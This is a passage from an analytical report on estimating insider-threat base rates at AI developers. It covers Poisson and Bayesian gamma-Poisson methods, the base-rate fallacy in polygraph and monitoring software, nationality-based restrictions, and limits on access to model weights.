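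One safeguard is for analysts to choose the detection share before calculating the rate, and to state what evidence would show that the share was wrong. For example, suppose an analyst thinks a company has 20 hidden insiders, each active for an average of four years. This implies that about five stop being active each year. If one in five of those is eventually discovered, the company should discover about one a year. The chance of five years without a discovery would then be less than 1%, so if that happened, the analyst should lower the estimate.

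A detection share between 10% and 50% is a reasonable working range for publicly known allegations at AI developers, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The lower end is close to the FBI's 8% rate for identifying leakers. The upper end matches Los Alamos, where courts convicted two of the four spies whom historians have identified. Dividing the crude rate of 0.12 per 1,000 person-years by these shares gives a range of 0.24 to 1.2. A share below 10% would need an explanation of the step at which the additional cases drop out.

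## Calculating a rate for one workforce

A company that wants a rate for its own staff has to combine outside figures with its own record, and its own record is usually short. The example below uses an invented AI developer. Every number in this table is illustrative:

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 |
| People who can reach the model weights | 100 |
| Length of the company's record | 2 years, or 6,000 person-years |
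| Incidents in the record | 1 (an engineer whom the company dismissed for copying confidential files) |
| Period to plan for | 3 years |

From the record alone, the rate is 1 incident in 6,000 person-years, or 0.17 per 1,000 person-years. A second case would have doubled this rate, and it would have been zero if nobody had read the log that exposed the engineer. The first step is therefore to work out how much a count this small could vary by chance.

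### The range around a small count

If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the average number is m, the chance of exactly k incidents is

exp(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

A count of three incidents is consistent with a wide range of averages. The chance of exactly three is 6% if the average is one and 3% if it is eight. The exact 95% range for the average runs from 0.62 to 8.77. At an average of 0.62, the chance of three or more incidents is 2.5%, and at 8.77 the chance of three or fewer is also 2.5%.

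On Apple's car project, prosecutors charged three people from a group with about 25,000 person-years. Dividing both ends of the range by 25,000 gives 0.025 to 0.35 per 1,000 person-years, so the top of the range is 14 times the bottom. The table applies the limits in McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* to that case and three others:

| Population | Incidents | Person-years | 95% range for the average count | Rate per 1,000 person-years |
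|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI developers, proved or admitted | 1 | 48,200 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.0005 to 0.12 |
| Apple car project, charged | 3 | 25,000 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.025 to 0.35 |
| Los Alamos, identified Soviet sources | 4 | 3,750 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 0.29 to 2.7 |
| Five AI developers, including allegations | 6 | 48,200 | 2.20 to 13.06 | 0.046 to 0.27 |

The range for Apple contains the whole range for allegations at AI developers, so these counts give no reason to think one workforce is more honest than the other. The ranges for Los Alamos and the AI developers do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain that difference. Larger counts give much narrower ranges, such as 0.20 to 0.31 for Google's 80 dismissals in 325,000 person-years.

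The exact method is slightly cautious because counts can only be whole numbers, so its range misses the true average less than 5% of the time, according to McMaster University. The alternative Pearson range for three incidents is 1.02 to 8.82, which would raise the lower limit for Apple from 0.025 to 0.041. Neither method accounts for wrong headcounts, undiscovered cases or the fact that Apple's project attracts attention because of its thefts.

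### What a clean record rules out

A company with no recorded incidents can use the rule of three:

upper limit of the rate = 3 ÷ person-years

The 3 comes from the Poisson formula. If the average is three incidents, the chance of seeing none is exp(−3), or about 5%, and a higher average makes that chance smaller. A company with 1,000 staff and no incidents in two years has 2,000 person-years, so its upper limit is 1.5 incidents per 1,000 person-years. That is higher than the estimated rate of spying at Los Alamos, so two years without incidents could not show that the company was safer than the wartime laboratory.

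The exact table gives 3.69 instead of 3 for a count of zero, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. The limit then becomes 1.8 per 1,000. The analyst can use either number if they state which one.

To rule out a rate of 0.2 per 1,000, a company needs 15,000 person-years without an incident. The hypothetical developer's whole staff would take five years to accumulate them. The 100 people who can reach the weights would take 150 years, which is too long for the developer to learn that group's rate from its clean record alone.

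These limits apply only to incidents that the company would have noticed. If it discovers one in three, the limit of 1.5 becomes 4.5.

### Adding outside data

Banks estimate their losses from fraud and other internal failures in a similar way, because serious losses are too rare for a bank to rely on its own records alone. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) describes how a bank can combine its own loss data with expert opinion and data from other banks. It uses the gamma-Poisson model for the frequency of losses.

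In this model, the analyst expresses outside knowledge as an imaginary earlier record, made up of a number of incidents (the shape) and a number of person-years (the exposure). This is the prior, the estimate before the company looks at its own record. The analyst then adds the company's real incidents to the shape and its real person-years to the exposure. The new average rate is total incidents divided by total person-years.

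In symbols, a gamma distribution with shape a and exposure b describes what the analyst believes about the rate, and its mean is a ÷ b. If the company records k incidents in T person-years, the updated distribution is also a gamma, with shape a + k and exposure b + T:

updated mean rate = (a + k) ÷ (b + T)

The prior for the invented developer has a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of 2,500 person-years, so its mean is 0.2 incidents per 1,000 person-years. Adding one incident in 6,000 person-years raises the shape to 1.5 and the exposure to 8,500, and lowers the mean to 0.18 per 1,000.

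The prior's mean of 0.2 per 1,000 person-years is a judgement based on technology companies. It lies between the crude rate of 0.12 for alleged incidents at AI developers and Google's dismissal rate of 0.25. The prior's exposure is small because those companies differ from the developer in unknown ways. If the analyst instead used Google's whole record as the prior, 80 dismissals in 325,000 person-years, the developer's own two years of data would account for less than 2% of the estimate.

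A shape of 0.5 also makes the prior very wide. Its 95% range is 0.0002 to 1.0 per 1,000, which includes the rate for Americans with security clearances and nearly reaches the rate at Los Alamos. Adding the developer's record narrows the range to 0.013–0.55.

The updated mean is also a weighted average of the company's own rate and the prior's. Shevchenko and Wüthrich call the weight on the company's own data the credibility weight:

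credibility weight = T ÷ (b + T)

Here the weight on the company's own data is 6,000 ÷ 8,500, or 71%. This weight grows as the company collects more data. It is also larger from the start if the analyst is less sure of the outside data and chooses a smaller b.

Another work on banks, *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009), estimates the gamma prior from industry data and multiplies each bank's rate by a measure of its size, such as the number of staff. This section uses person-years as the measure of size. Both methods assume that incidents rise in proportion to headcount, although incidents barely rose with headcount in the Ponemon Institute's survey.

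With so little data, one incident makes a large difference:

| Incidents in 6,000 person-years | Updated mean per 1,000 | Chance of an incident among all staff in 3 years | Chance among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 30% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 66% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 84% | 8.3% |

A company should therefore decide what counts as an incident before it opens its personnel files. One borderline case could otherwise triple the estimate.

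The developer can update the estimate every year without going back to the old data, because each year's result becomes the next year's prior. After a third year without an incident, the exposure would rise to 11,500 and the mean would fall to 0.13.

### The chance of an incident in three years

An earlier formula gave the chance of at least one incident when the rate is known. When the rate itself is uncertain, the gamma-Poisson model gives

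P = 1 − (b ÷ (b + t))^a

where a and b are the updated shape and exposure, and t is the number of person-years in the planning period. The developer's whole staff will work 9,000 person-years in three years:

P = 1 − (8,500 ÷ 17,500)^1.5 = 66%

For the 100 people who can reach the weights, t is 300 and P is 5%.

Using the mean rate of 0.18 in the earlier formula would give 80% for the whole staff instead of 66%. A simpler case shows why 80% is too high. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.4 per 1,000 person-years. Over 9,000 person-years, the chance of an incident is 0% at the first rate and 97% at the second, which averages to about 49%. Using the mean rate of 0.2 would give 83%.

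The expected number of incidents is 1.8 in both calculations. But if the true rate is 0.4, most of the additional incidents happen at a company that has already had one, so they do little to raise the chance of at least one incident.

Uncertainty about the rate also makes a large number of incidents more likely. The invented developer has a 7% chance of five or more incidents in three years under the gamma-Poisson model, compared with 2% if the analyst treats the mean rate as certain. A planner who looked only at the fall from 80% to 66% could wrongly conclude that uncertainty only lowers the risk.

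For the 100 people, the two methods give almost the same answer, 5.1% and 5.2%, because repeat incidents are very unlikely in so small a group. The simpler formula is good enough for a group this size.

All these figures are for recorded incidents. If the company discovers only a third of incidents, the true rate is three times as high, which has the same effect on the formula as multiplying t by three. The chance for the 100 people becomes 1 − (8,500 ÷ 9,400)^1.5, or 14%, and the chance for the whole staff becomes 88%. The share of incidents discovered affects the result more than most of the other inputs. The chance for the 100 people would be 10% if the company discovered half of incidents, and 36% if it discovered a tenth.

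The calculation also assumes that the 100 people are as likely to offend as everyone else. If their greater access doubled their rate, the 14% would rise to 25%. Both figures cover incidents of any kind, not only theft of the weights.

### Technology firms or vetted workforces

No published rate comes from a workforce much like the developer's. Greitzer and Ferryman, in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, link the difficulty of finding base rates to the large overlap between normal and malicious behaviour. The analyst has to choose among imperfect reference classes, and the choice can matter enormously. The table below gives every prior a shape of 0.5 and sets the exposure to match the rate in that population:

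| Source of the prior | Prior mean per 1,000 | Exposure | Mean after one incident in 6,000 | All staff, 3 years | The 100, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1.1 | 455 | 0.23 | 73% | 6.6% |
| Technology firms | 0.2 | 2,500 | 0.18 | 66% | 5.1% |
| Whole Manhattan Project | 0.04 | 12,500 | 0.08 | 45% | 2.4% |
| US clearance holders | 0.0006 | 833,000 | 0.002 | 1.6% | 0.05% |

The first three prior means differ by a factor of 27, but the updated estimates differ by a factor of less than three because the developer's own record strongly affects them. The estimate based on clearance holders triples but remains far below the others. With a shape of 0.5, its low prior mean requires a very large exposure, and another 6,000 person-years increase that exposure by less than 1%.

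The resulting rate of 0.002 is hard to believe after the developer has already had an incident. The model produces this rate because its gamma prior is a conjugate prior. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), written for medical trials that reuse older data, notes that conjugate priors always lead to a compromise between the prior and the data, even when the two conflict badly.

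The remedy in that work is a mixture of two priors. The analyst keeps the prior from the outside data but gives some weight to a second, much vaguer prior in case the outside data are not relevant. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the two priors as competing models. Each prior gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the new data.

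The same method can compare two reference classes. Suppose the developer's managers think there is a 90% chance that their carefully selected staff resemble clearance holders and a 10% chance that they resemble technology firm employees. The chance of exactly one incident in 6,000 person-years was 19% under the prior from technology firms and 0.36%, about 54 times lower, under the prior from clearance holders. After the incident, the probability that staff resemble technology firm employees rises from 10% to 86%, and the chance of another incident among all staff in three years is 57%.

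Two years without an incident would have been much weaker evidence, because both priors made that fairly likely (54% for technology firms and more than 99% for clearance holders). The managers' confidence in the clearance-holder prior would have risen only from 90% to 94%.

This comparison is fair only if both sources count the same kind of act. The figure for clearance holders covers cases of espionage and related crimes supported by strong evidence, while the developer's incident was a dismissal for copying files. If the developer wants a rate for espionage alone, and nothing suggests that the engineer worked for a foreign state, its own record has no incidents, which is consistent with the low rate. Technology firms are clearly the better source for thefts and leaks that lead to dismissal.

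Published data from any reference class may also omit the worst cases. Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that data on banks' losses usually exclude banks that have collapsed. A start-up that failed after an employee took its only valuable technology would likewise be missing from most lists of incidents at technology firms.

### When to widen the prior

Averaging works when the sources measure the same thing and differ mainly by chance. Google's dismissal rates for 2018 to 2020, for example, came from one company and were fairly close together, so pooling the three years makes sense.

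The rates for technology firms and clearance holders differ more than 300-fold, which chance cannot explain. Their simple average, 0.1 per 1,000, describes neither group. The geometric mean, which suits numbers of very different sizes, is 0.011 per 1,000, so the choice of average would change the answer ninefold.

When sources disagree this much and nobody has settled why, for example whether vetting works or only access matters, the analyst should use a prior wide enough to cover both possibilities. A mixture prior makes this explicit, because the analyst has to state how likely each explanation is. The analyst should fix these weights before anyone looks at the company's record, so that managers can't choose weights that produce the answer they want.

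Dividing the shape and exposure of a single gamma prior by the same number also widens it. A shape of 0.1 and an exposure of 500 still give a mean of 0.2 per 1,000, but the credibility weight on the developer's own record rises from 71% to 92%. With one incident, the updated rate is 0.17 per 1,000, nearly the same as with the original prior.

With no incidents, however, the updated rate would be 0.015 instead of 0.06. A gamma prior with a very small shape parameter puts most of its probability close to zero, so even a short clean record produces a very low estimate. An analyst who widens a prior to be cautious should check the estimate it gives after a clean record.

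### Errors that distort the estimate

The same incident can enter the calculation twice. If xAI used the industry rate of 0.12 as its prior and then added its own record, it would count its three alleged incidents again. It should first remove its cases and person-years from the industry figures, which lowers the rate to 0.07.

Analysts can also correct for undiscovered incidents twice. If one analyst triples the developer's rate to allow for them, and a colleague who receives the result triples it again, the chance for the 100 people comes out at 34% instead of 14%.

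Errors in the denominator often arise when a company uses a rate for its whole staff on a smaller group, or the reverse. Suppose the dismissed engineer was one of the 100 people with access to the weights. That group worked 200 person-years in two years, so with the same prior its updated rate is 1.5 ÷ 2,700, or 0.56 per 1,000 person-years, and its chance of an incident in three years is 15%. Applying that rate to all 3,000 staff would give five expected incidents in three years, compared with 1.6 at the whole-staff rate.

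Even for the group itself, 15% is too high if the analyst singled out the group only because the engineer belonged to it. Almost any offender belongs to some small team whose rate would look alarming. The company should decide which groups to study before it checks who was responsible.

A single notorious case can also determine the calculated rate. Shevchenko and Wüthrich describe a loss that happens on average once in 100 years but occurs by chance in the first two years of a bank's records. The rate calculated from those records alone would be one loss every two years, which is 50 times too high. Shevchenko and Wüthrich add that the bank must still take the event into account.

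The gamma-Poisson model lets a bank do both. If its prior is half an event in 50 years, the updated rate is 1.5 ÷ 52, or about one event every 35 years. That is still nearly three times the true rate, but much closer to it.

A similar problem arises when a company starts to estimate insider risk only after an incident. The incident is then certain to be in the record, so the two years before it are not a fair sample. Calculating the rate with and without the case is a useful check. For the invented developer, the chance of an incident among all staff within three years is 66% with the engineer and 30% without him.

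The Poisson formulas also assume that incidents are independent, which is wrong when one recruiter approaches several people. For example, a court convicted three TSMC engineers alongside their former colleague Chen Li-ming, in a ruling subject to appeal. Statistically, the three engineers are closer to one event than to three. If they are counted as one event, the top of the 95% range is about 220 times the bottom, compared with 14 times if they are counted as three.

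Suppose every incident among the developer's 100 people involved a recruiter who won over two of them, while the expected number of insiders stayed the same. The chance of any recorded incident in three years would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%, because there would be half as many incidents on average. But the chance of at least two insiders would rise from about 0.2% to 2.6%. A safeguard that requires two people to approve a copy of the weights fails if both work for the same recruiter.

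Past rates can also become out of date. Records from 2023 come from a time when AI developers were much smaller and their models less valuable. A foreign government may try harder to recruit their staff now. Shevchenko and Wüthrich warn that past loss data cannot reflect a changed environment or a new control. They recommend that experts adjust the estimate when conditions change, then keep updating it with new data.

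If all incidents come from attempts to recruit employees, and the developer's security staff think that these attempts have doubled and succeed as often as before, the developer can double t in the formula. The chance of a recorded incident in three years then rises from 66% to 82% for the whole staff, and from 5% to 10% for the 100. Nobody has published a measured factor for AI developers, so the developer should present the doubling as a judgement and also show the result without it.

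A company that thinks conditions have changed, but does not know in which direction, can give its old data less weight. Halving the updated shape and exposure, to 0.75 and 4,250, leaves the developer's rate at 0.18 per 1,000 but lets new evidence change it faster. If two incidents occurred the next year, the rate would rise to 0.38, compared with 0.30 if the old data had kept their full weight.

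## Screening and monitoring when few are guilty

A base rate gives the number of insiders to expect in a workforce but does not identify them. The earlier example, a developer with 5,000 staff, had an average of two active insiders at a time. Screening everyone to find those two means also testing 4,998 innocent people, and even a small error rate produces far more false positives (innocent people flagged) than there are insiders.

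### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, who take a polygraph test more accurate than the research gave any reason to expect. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, it would flag eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of the people flagged would be a spy.

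A stricter threshold would reduce the false positives to 39 but catch only two of the ten spies. The test would classify more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but declaring everyone innocent would be correct for 99.9% of them. The other eight spies would pass, and their managers might watch them less closely as a result.

Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than this. In nearly all the studies the council reviewed, examiners asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime, whereas screening relies on vague questions about a whole career. Spies can also train to beat the test, as Ana Montes did in Cuba. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation.

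The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the 16% false positive rate in the council's first example, testing 20,000 innocent people would flag 3,200 of them, and testing 2,250, the midpoint of the new range, would flag 360.

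### Bayes' rule for a developer

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged person is guilty:

chance of guilt = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If a developer has two insiders among 5,000 staff, a test that catches 80% of insiders and flags 5% of innocent people will flag 1.6 insiders on average and about 250 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is about 0.6%.

Finding a larger share of the insiders would hardly help. A test that caught both every time would raise the chance only to 0.8%. Flagging fewer innocent people makes much more difference:

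| Innocent people flagged | Number flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 24% |
| 0.03% | 1.5 | 52% |

The estimate of two insiders could easily be wrong, but even a large error would not change the conclusion. If there were 20 insiders instead of two, about 94% of the people flagged by the original test would still be innocent.

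If the 100 people who can access the model weights are as likely to offend as everyone else, testing only them leaves the chance of guilt at 0.6%. But the test would flag only about five innocent people, few enough for the company to investigate each case properly.

Suppose the developer gives everyone who fails the first test a second one that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. About 12.5 innocent people and 1.28 insiders would fail both, so the chance that a person who is flagged is guilty would rise from 0.6% after one test to about 9% after two. However, the developer would miss 36% of insiders instead of 20%.

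The likelihood ratio, d ÷ f, gives the same result. It is 80% ÷ 5% = 16, so each failed test multiplies the odds of guilt by 16 if the tests are independent. The odds start at 1 to 2,499 and become about 1 to 156 after one failed test and 1 to 10 after two.

Real tests are seldom independent, because the same innocent trait often causes false alarms on more than one of them. An engineer who runs experiments at night may trigger one alarm for logging in at 3 a.m. and another for moving large files outside office hours. If the second test flagged half of the innocent people flagged by the first, 125 of them would still be under suspicion, and a person flagged by both tests would have only a 1% chance of being guilty.

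Suspicion can also affect the second test directly. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may respond like liars when others believe they are guilty. An employee who knows that software has flagged him may therefore fail a polygraph out of fear. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different screening methods, but it found no serious studies of how well the combinations work.

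### Intrusion alarms and insider-detection software

Automated alarms have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that generates a million log records a day and assumes two daily intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, a security officer would face 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real.

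Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Research on power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. In the published results he compared, detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. False alarms are an even bigger problem when looking for insiders, because Axelsson's network had two intrusions every day and a developer may have one incident every two years.

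The developer's 5,000 staff work about 1.25 million person-days a year. Suppose its two insiders each do something visible on 20 of those days, and software flags 70% of these 40 days, or 28. For half of all alarms to be real, the software could raise only 28 false alarms a year, or about one per 45,000 innocent person-days. At one false alarm per 1,000 innocent person-days, it would raise about 1,250 a year and, if they fell at random, flag about 22% of the innocent staff at least once.

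Much of the research on insider-detection software uses CERT's synthetic dataset. The most widely used version has 70 malicious users among 1,000, which is 175 times the developer's share. Malicious acts are much rarer in this dataset. *MambaITD* (2025) reports 7,323 labelled malicious events among nearly 33 million, or about one in 4,500. The study increased the share of malicious examples in its training data, a common way to teach software to recognise rare events, so performance on that data reveals little about how often the software would raise false alarms at work.

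Accuracy is a particularly misleading measure when threats are rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models on 381 normal log entries and four that recorded insider threats. Both models found all four threats, but one also wrongly flagged slightly more than 10% of the normal entries, or about ten for every real threat. That model was about 90% accurate, whereas software that called every entry harmless would have been 99% accurate. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) argues for judging detectors mainly by how their precision (the share of alarms that are correct) changes as they find more of the insiders.

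*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that waits for several kinds of evidence before it confirms an alarm. On CERT data for 252 users, the system reduced false positives from about 80 a day to about six. At the same rate per person, a company with 5,000 staff would still get about 125 a day. Waiting for more evidence also delays confirmation, which matters if the insider is already copying files.

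In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) had ten language models look for insiders in 51 days of records from a simulated company. On records from before the insiders did anything wrong, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but one model flagged 39. That model's final verdicts still scored as well as those of a model that had flagged only one. Eight of the ten models also ended up suspecting an employee who had been tricked over the phone by the insider, who then hijacked his account.

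A false positive rate of one in 48 would mean flagging about 104 innocent people at the developer. If the software also caught both insiders, about 2% of those flagged would be guilty. With only 48 people in the test, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, so the software might flag only two or three innocent people or more than 500. Detectors also tend to do worse on unfamiliar data. Flynt cites an experiment in which existing methods averaged 0.99 out of 1 on CERT data but 0.83 on a newer simulation. The score combines precision with the share of threats found.

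A test can also be too easy. Greitzer and Ferryman describe adding writing by six notorious people, including the CIA traitor Aldrich Ames, Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler, to emails from 167 people. Software that scored word use for personality traits ranked all six highest for neuroticism. They acknowledge that the added writing differed obviously from the emails in format and period, which makes the six much easier to pick out than a disloyal office worker among loyal colleagues.

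Alerts are far more likely to be correct where wrongdoing is common. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts correct. That software looks for missed evidence in security incidents already under investigation, and it does not specialise in insiders. The developer's hypothetical test, with its likelihood ratio of 16, would also be right about 80% of the people it flagged if one in five of those it examined were guilty.

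### Checks at hiring

Screening applicants means predicting behaviour that may be years away. Integrity tests are designed to do this with questions about honesty, attitudes to theft and past misconduct. In 2012 Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined 104 studies of these tests and found a correlation of 0.32 between scores and harmful behaviour at work. In studies that measured behaviour from company records instead of employees' own reports, the correlation was only 0.15. People who admit to misconduct on a test may simply be more willing to admit to it later.

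Correlations this small can help a shop reduce petty theft, which is common, but they are of little use for finding one thief in 1,000 applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom would eventually steal secrets, and the company rejects the 1,000 with the worst scores. If scores and dishonesty both follow a bell curve, the company would reject about two of the ten with a correlation of 0.15, and about four with a correlation of 0.32. At least 996 of the 1,000 rejected applicants would not have stolen secrets. The example also assumes that the tests predict espionage as well as they predict ordinary misconduct, which nobody has shown.

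Background checks work better when they establish facts, such as whether an applicant's name, degree and previous job are genuine. Such checks make relatively few mistakes. Developers have reason to make them, since Anthropic told investors in a filing that people had sought jobs with it under false identities (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*).

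Using past conduct to predict betrayal is much harder. The National Research Council asked whether past drug use, or lying about it, predicts spying at all. Checks made at hiring cannot catch people who turn against their employer later, and Anthropic's filing warns that states and competitors could pressure existing staff. Repeating the checks every few years could reveal new debts or undeclared business interests, but it would also produce false positives, because most people with debts are loyal.

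The US government may now help companies with these checks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave several national security departments and agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, along with sharing intelligence and improving the security of data centres.

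That wording does not oblige companies to accept help or the government to vet anyone, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the effort is voluntary. The memorandum also does not specify which staff the government would check, what records it would use or whether a rejected applicant could appeal. Agencies may know things a company cannot find out, such as that a supposed investor works for a foreign intelligence service. Such specific information would help more than another general judgement of someone's character.

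### Restricting foreign nationals

Some people worried about espionage by China or other states would keep nationals of rival states away from an AI developer's most sensitive work. Their main argument is that these states can coerce people as well as recruit them. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist intelligence work, and a researcher with parents there may fear what will happen to them if he refuses. He could be honest when the company hires him and still give in later. Export-control rules already require companies to get licences before showing certain technology to some foreign nationals.

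Supporters can add that missing a thief can do far more harm than suspecting an innocent employee. Moving an innocent researcher to another project may deprive the company of some of his best work, while the theft of a model could cost it billions of dollars.

The main objection is that nationality predicts very little. Suppose 1,000 of the developer's 5,000 staff are nationals of a rival state, and both insiders are among them. Excluding the whole group would remove both insiders and 998 innocent people. Even in this extreme case, the likelihood ratio is only 5, less than a third of the hypothetical test's. If only one insider belonged to the group, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and the other insider would keep access.

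A foreign government can also recruit people who are not its nationals. Prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of acting for Saudi Arabia. Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi national, but Ahmad Abouammo was an American citizen. A ban on Saudis would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo, the only one of the two whom a court has convicted.

Restrictions based on nationality or birthplace would deprive AI developers of an unusually large share of their potential staff. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, people with first degrees from China made up 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with first degrees from the United States. Many have since become U.S. citizens or permanent residents, so a nationality rule would not cover all of them, and a birthplace rule would exclude some Americans.

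US law also generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin, or from rejecting permanent residents and refugees because they are not citizens. Employers may require citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract does, but not because of a general worry about espionage. Temporary visa holders have less protection.

Watching one group more closely can also distort the evidence about it. If a company reads every log for its Chinese staff and a tenth of the logs for everyone else, it will find ten times as many violations per person among the Chinese staff even if both groups behave identically. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools for predicting violence, argues that unequal surveillance also lowers the best precision any method can achieve with the resulting data. The National Research Council cites evidence of a related fault in polygraph tests, where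 truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the responses examiners expect from liars.

Developers have a stronger case for taking coercion seriously than for excluding whole nationalities. They can ask everyone with sensitive access about foreign business interests and relatives whom a government could threaten, and give them someone to call if they come under pressure. This covers an American with a Chinese business partner as well as a Chinese researcher with family in Beijing. The approach depends on staff reporting pressure, and they are less likely to do that if they expect to lose their jobs.

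### What monitoring is still good for

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it monitors staff for insider risk, and it has hired people from American intelligence agencies for the work, according to Constantin. Such monitoring can be useful even when the base rate is low. Someone who fails the hypothetical test is 16 times as likely to be an insider as the average employee, so an investigator with time to examine only 50 people should start with those the test flagged.

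Greitzer and Ferryman propose measuring this benefit directly. Experts would review a mixture of people chosen by the software and people chosen at random, without knowing which were which. If they judged 24 of 50 people chosen by the software worth investigating, but only one of 50 chosen at random, the software's "enrichment ratio" would be 24. Even with a ratio of 2, a team of five could find as many such people as a team of ten without the software. But the measure depends on the experts' judgement, and a person worth investigating is not necessarily guilty.

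Greitzer and Ferryman warn that confronting an employee who has broken no rule may harm an innocent person, invite a lawsuit or aggravate the stress that made the employee look risky. In a study they cite of ten attacks by insiders, nine of the attackers had been through serious crises at work. A company has good reason to support staff in crisis, but a crisis is weak grounds for an accusation. If 5% of innocent staff were going through something similar, only 0.7% of the people in crisis would be malicious insiders.

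Monitoring can also deter people. An engineer who expects someone to read the logs may decide against copying a file, and deterring him creates no false positive. The National Research Council thought the polygraph might discourage violations and prompt confessions because people believe in it, whatever its accuracy. The council did not quantify this effect, and a company can't count the thefts its logs prevented. The council also warned that managers who believe in the polygraph may neglect other precautions. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026), a report on nuclear facilities, notes that AI can monitor activity around the clock but also threatens privacy and gives attackers another system to target.

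Records are most useful once a company knows that something has happened, because there are then far fewer suspects. Suppose a confidential file appears at a competitor and the logs show that 40 people had opened it. If one of them took it, each starts with a 2.5% chance of guilt instead of 0.04%. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises that to 29%, and a second, independent piece raises it to 87%. The camera that OpenAI installed after finding the hidden recorder covered only one television, which few people had reason to look behind, so it was likely to produce far fewer false positives than a search of the whole staff for people who seem suspicious.

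## Setting access rules and budgets from the estimate

A developer can act on an estimated rate without knowing which insiders would steal, leak or sabotage. It can limit how many people have access to an asset, require a second person to approve dangerous actions, and match its security spending to the expected loss. It can apply these measures to everyone in a group without accusing anyone, whereas most of the people a screening test flags are innocent.

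### How many people should have access

A developer should expect fewer incidents when fewer people can reach an asset. Suppose the actual rate is 0.5 incidents per 1,000 person-years, which is roughly the invented developer's estimate if it discovers only a third of incidents. A group of 1,000 people then has one incident every two years on average. Cutting the group to 50 people reduces that to one every 40 years, and the chance of at least one incident in three years falls from 78% to 7%.

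This assumes that the rate per person stays the same. It may rise, because a recruiter who wants the weights will stop approaching the other 950 people and concentrate on the 50. In Herbig's study, about 41% of the American spies since 1990 whose route into spying is known were recruited by someone else. Suppose recruiters were behind the same share of incidents at the developer before access was restricted, and succeed as often afterward. Those incidents would not fall, the rest would fall by 95%, and the total would fall by only 56%. The rate within the group of 50 would be 4.4 per 1,000, about nine times the original.

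That is a pessimistic case, because a recruiter with fewer people to choose from is less likely to find a willing one. If one person in 100 would accept an offer, a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes someone who would, but a group of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one. A group of 50 is also small enough for the developer to brief each person individually on how recruiters work.

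RAND (2024), in its report on protecting model weights, suggests a different limit for each kind of access:

| Kind of access | Suggested limit | Expected incidents a year at 0.5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on output | 100 people | 0.05 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 people | 0.025 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 people | 0.01 |

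The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The arithmetic cannot settle the dispute, but it does imply that each further cut prevents fewer incidents. Going from 1,000 people to 100 prevents 0.45 incidents a year, while going from 100 to 20 prevents 0.04.

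A cap on output lets researchers experiment on a model's weights without being able to take them. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may export 1 gigabyte a month, so one person would need 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the data or less, since a compressed or partial copy may still work well. Copying a tenth would take about eight years.

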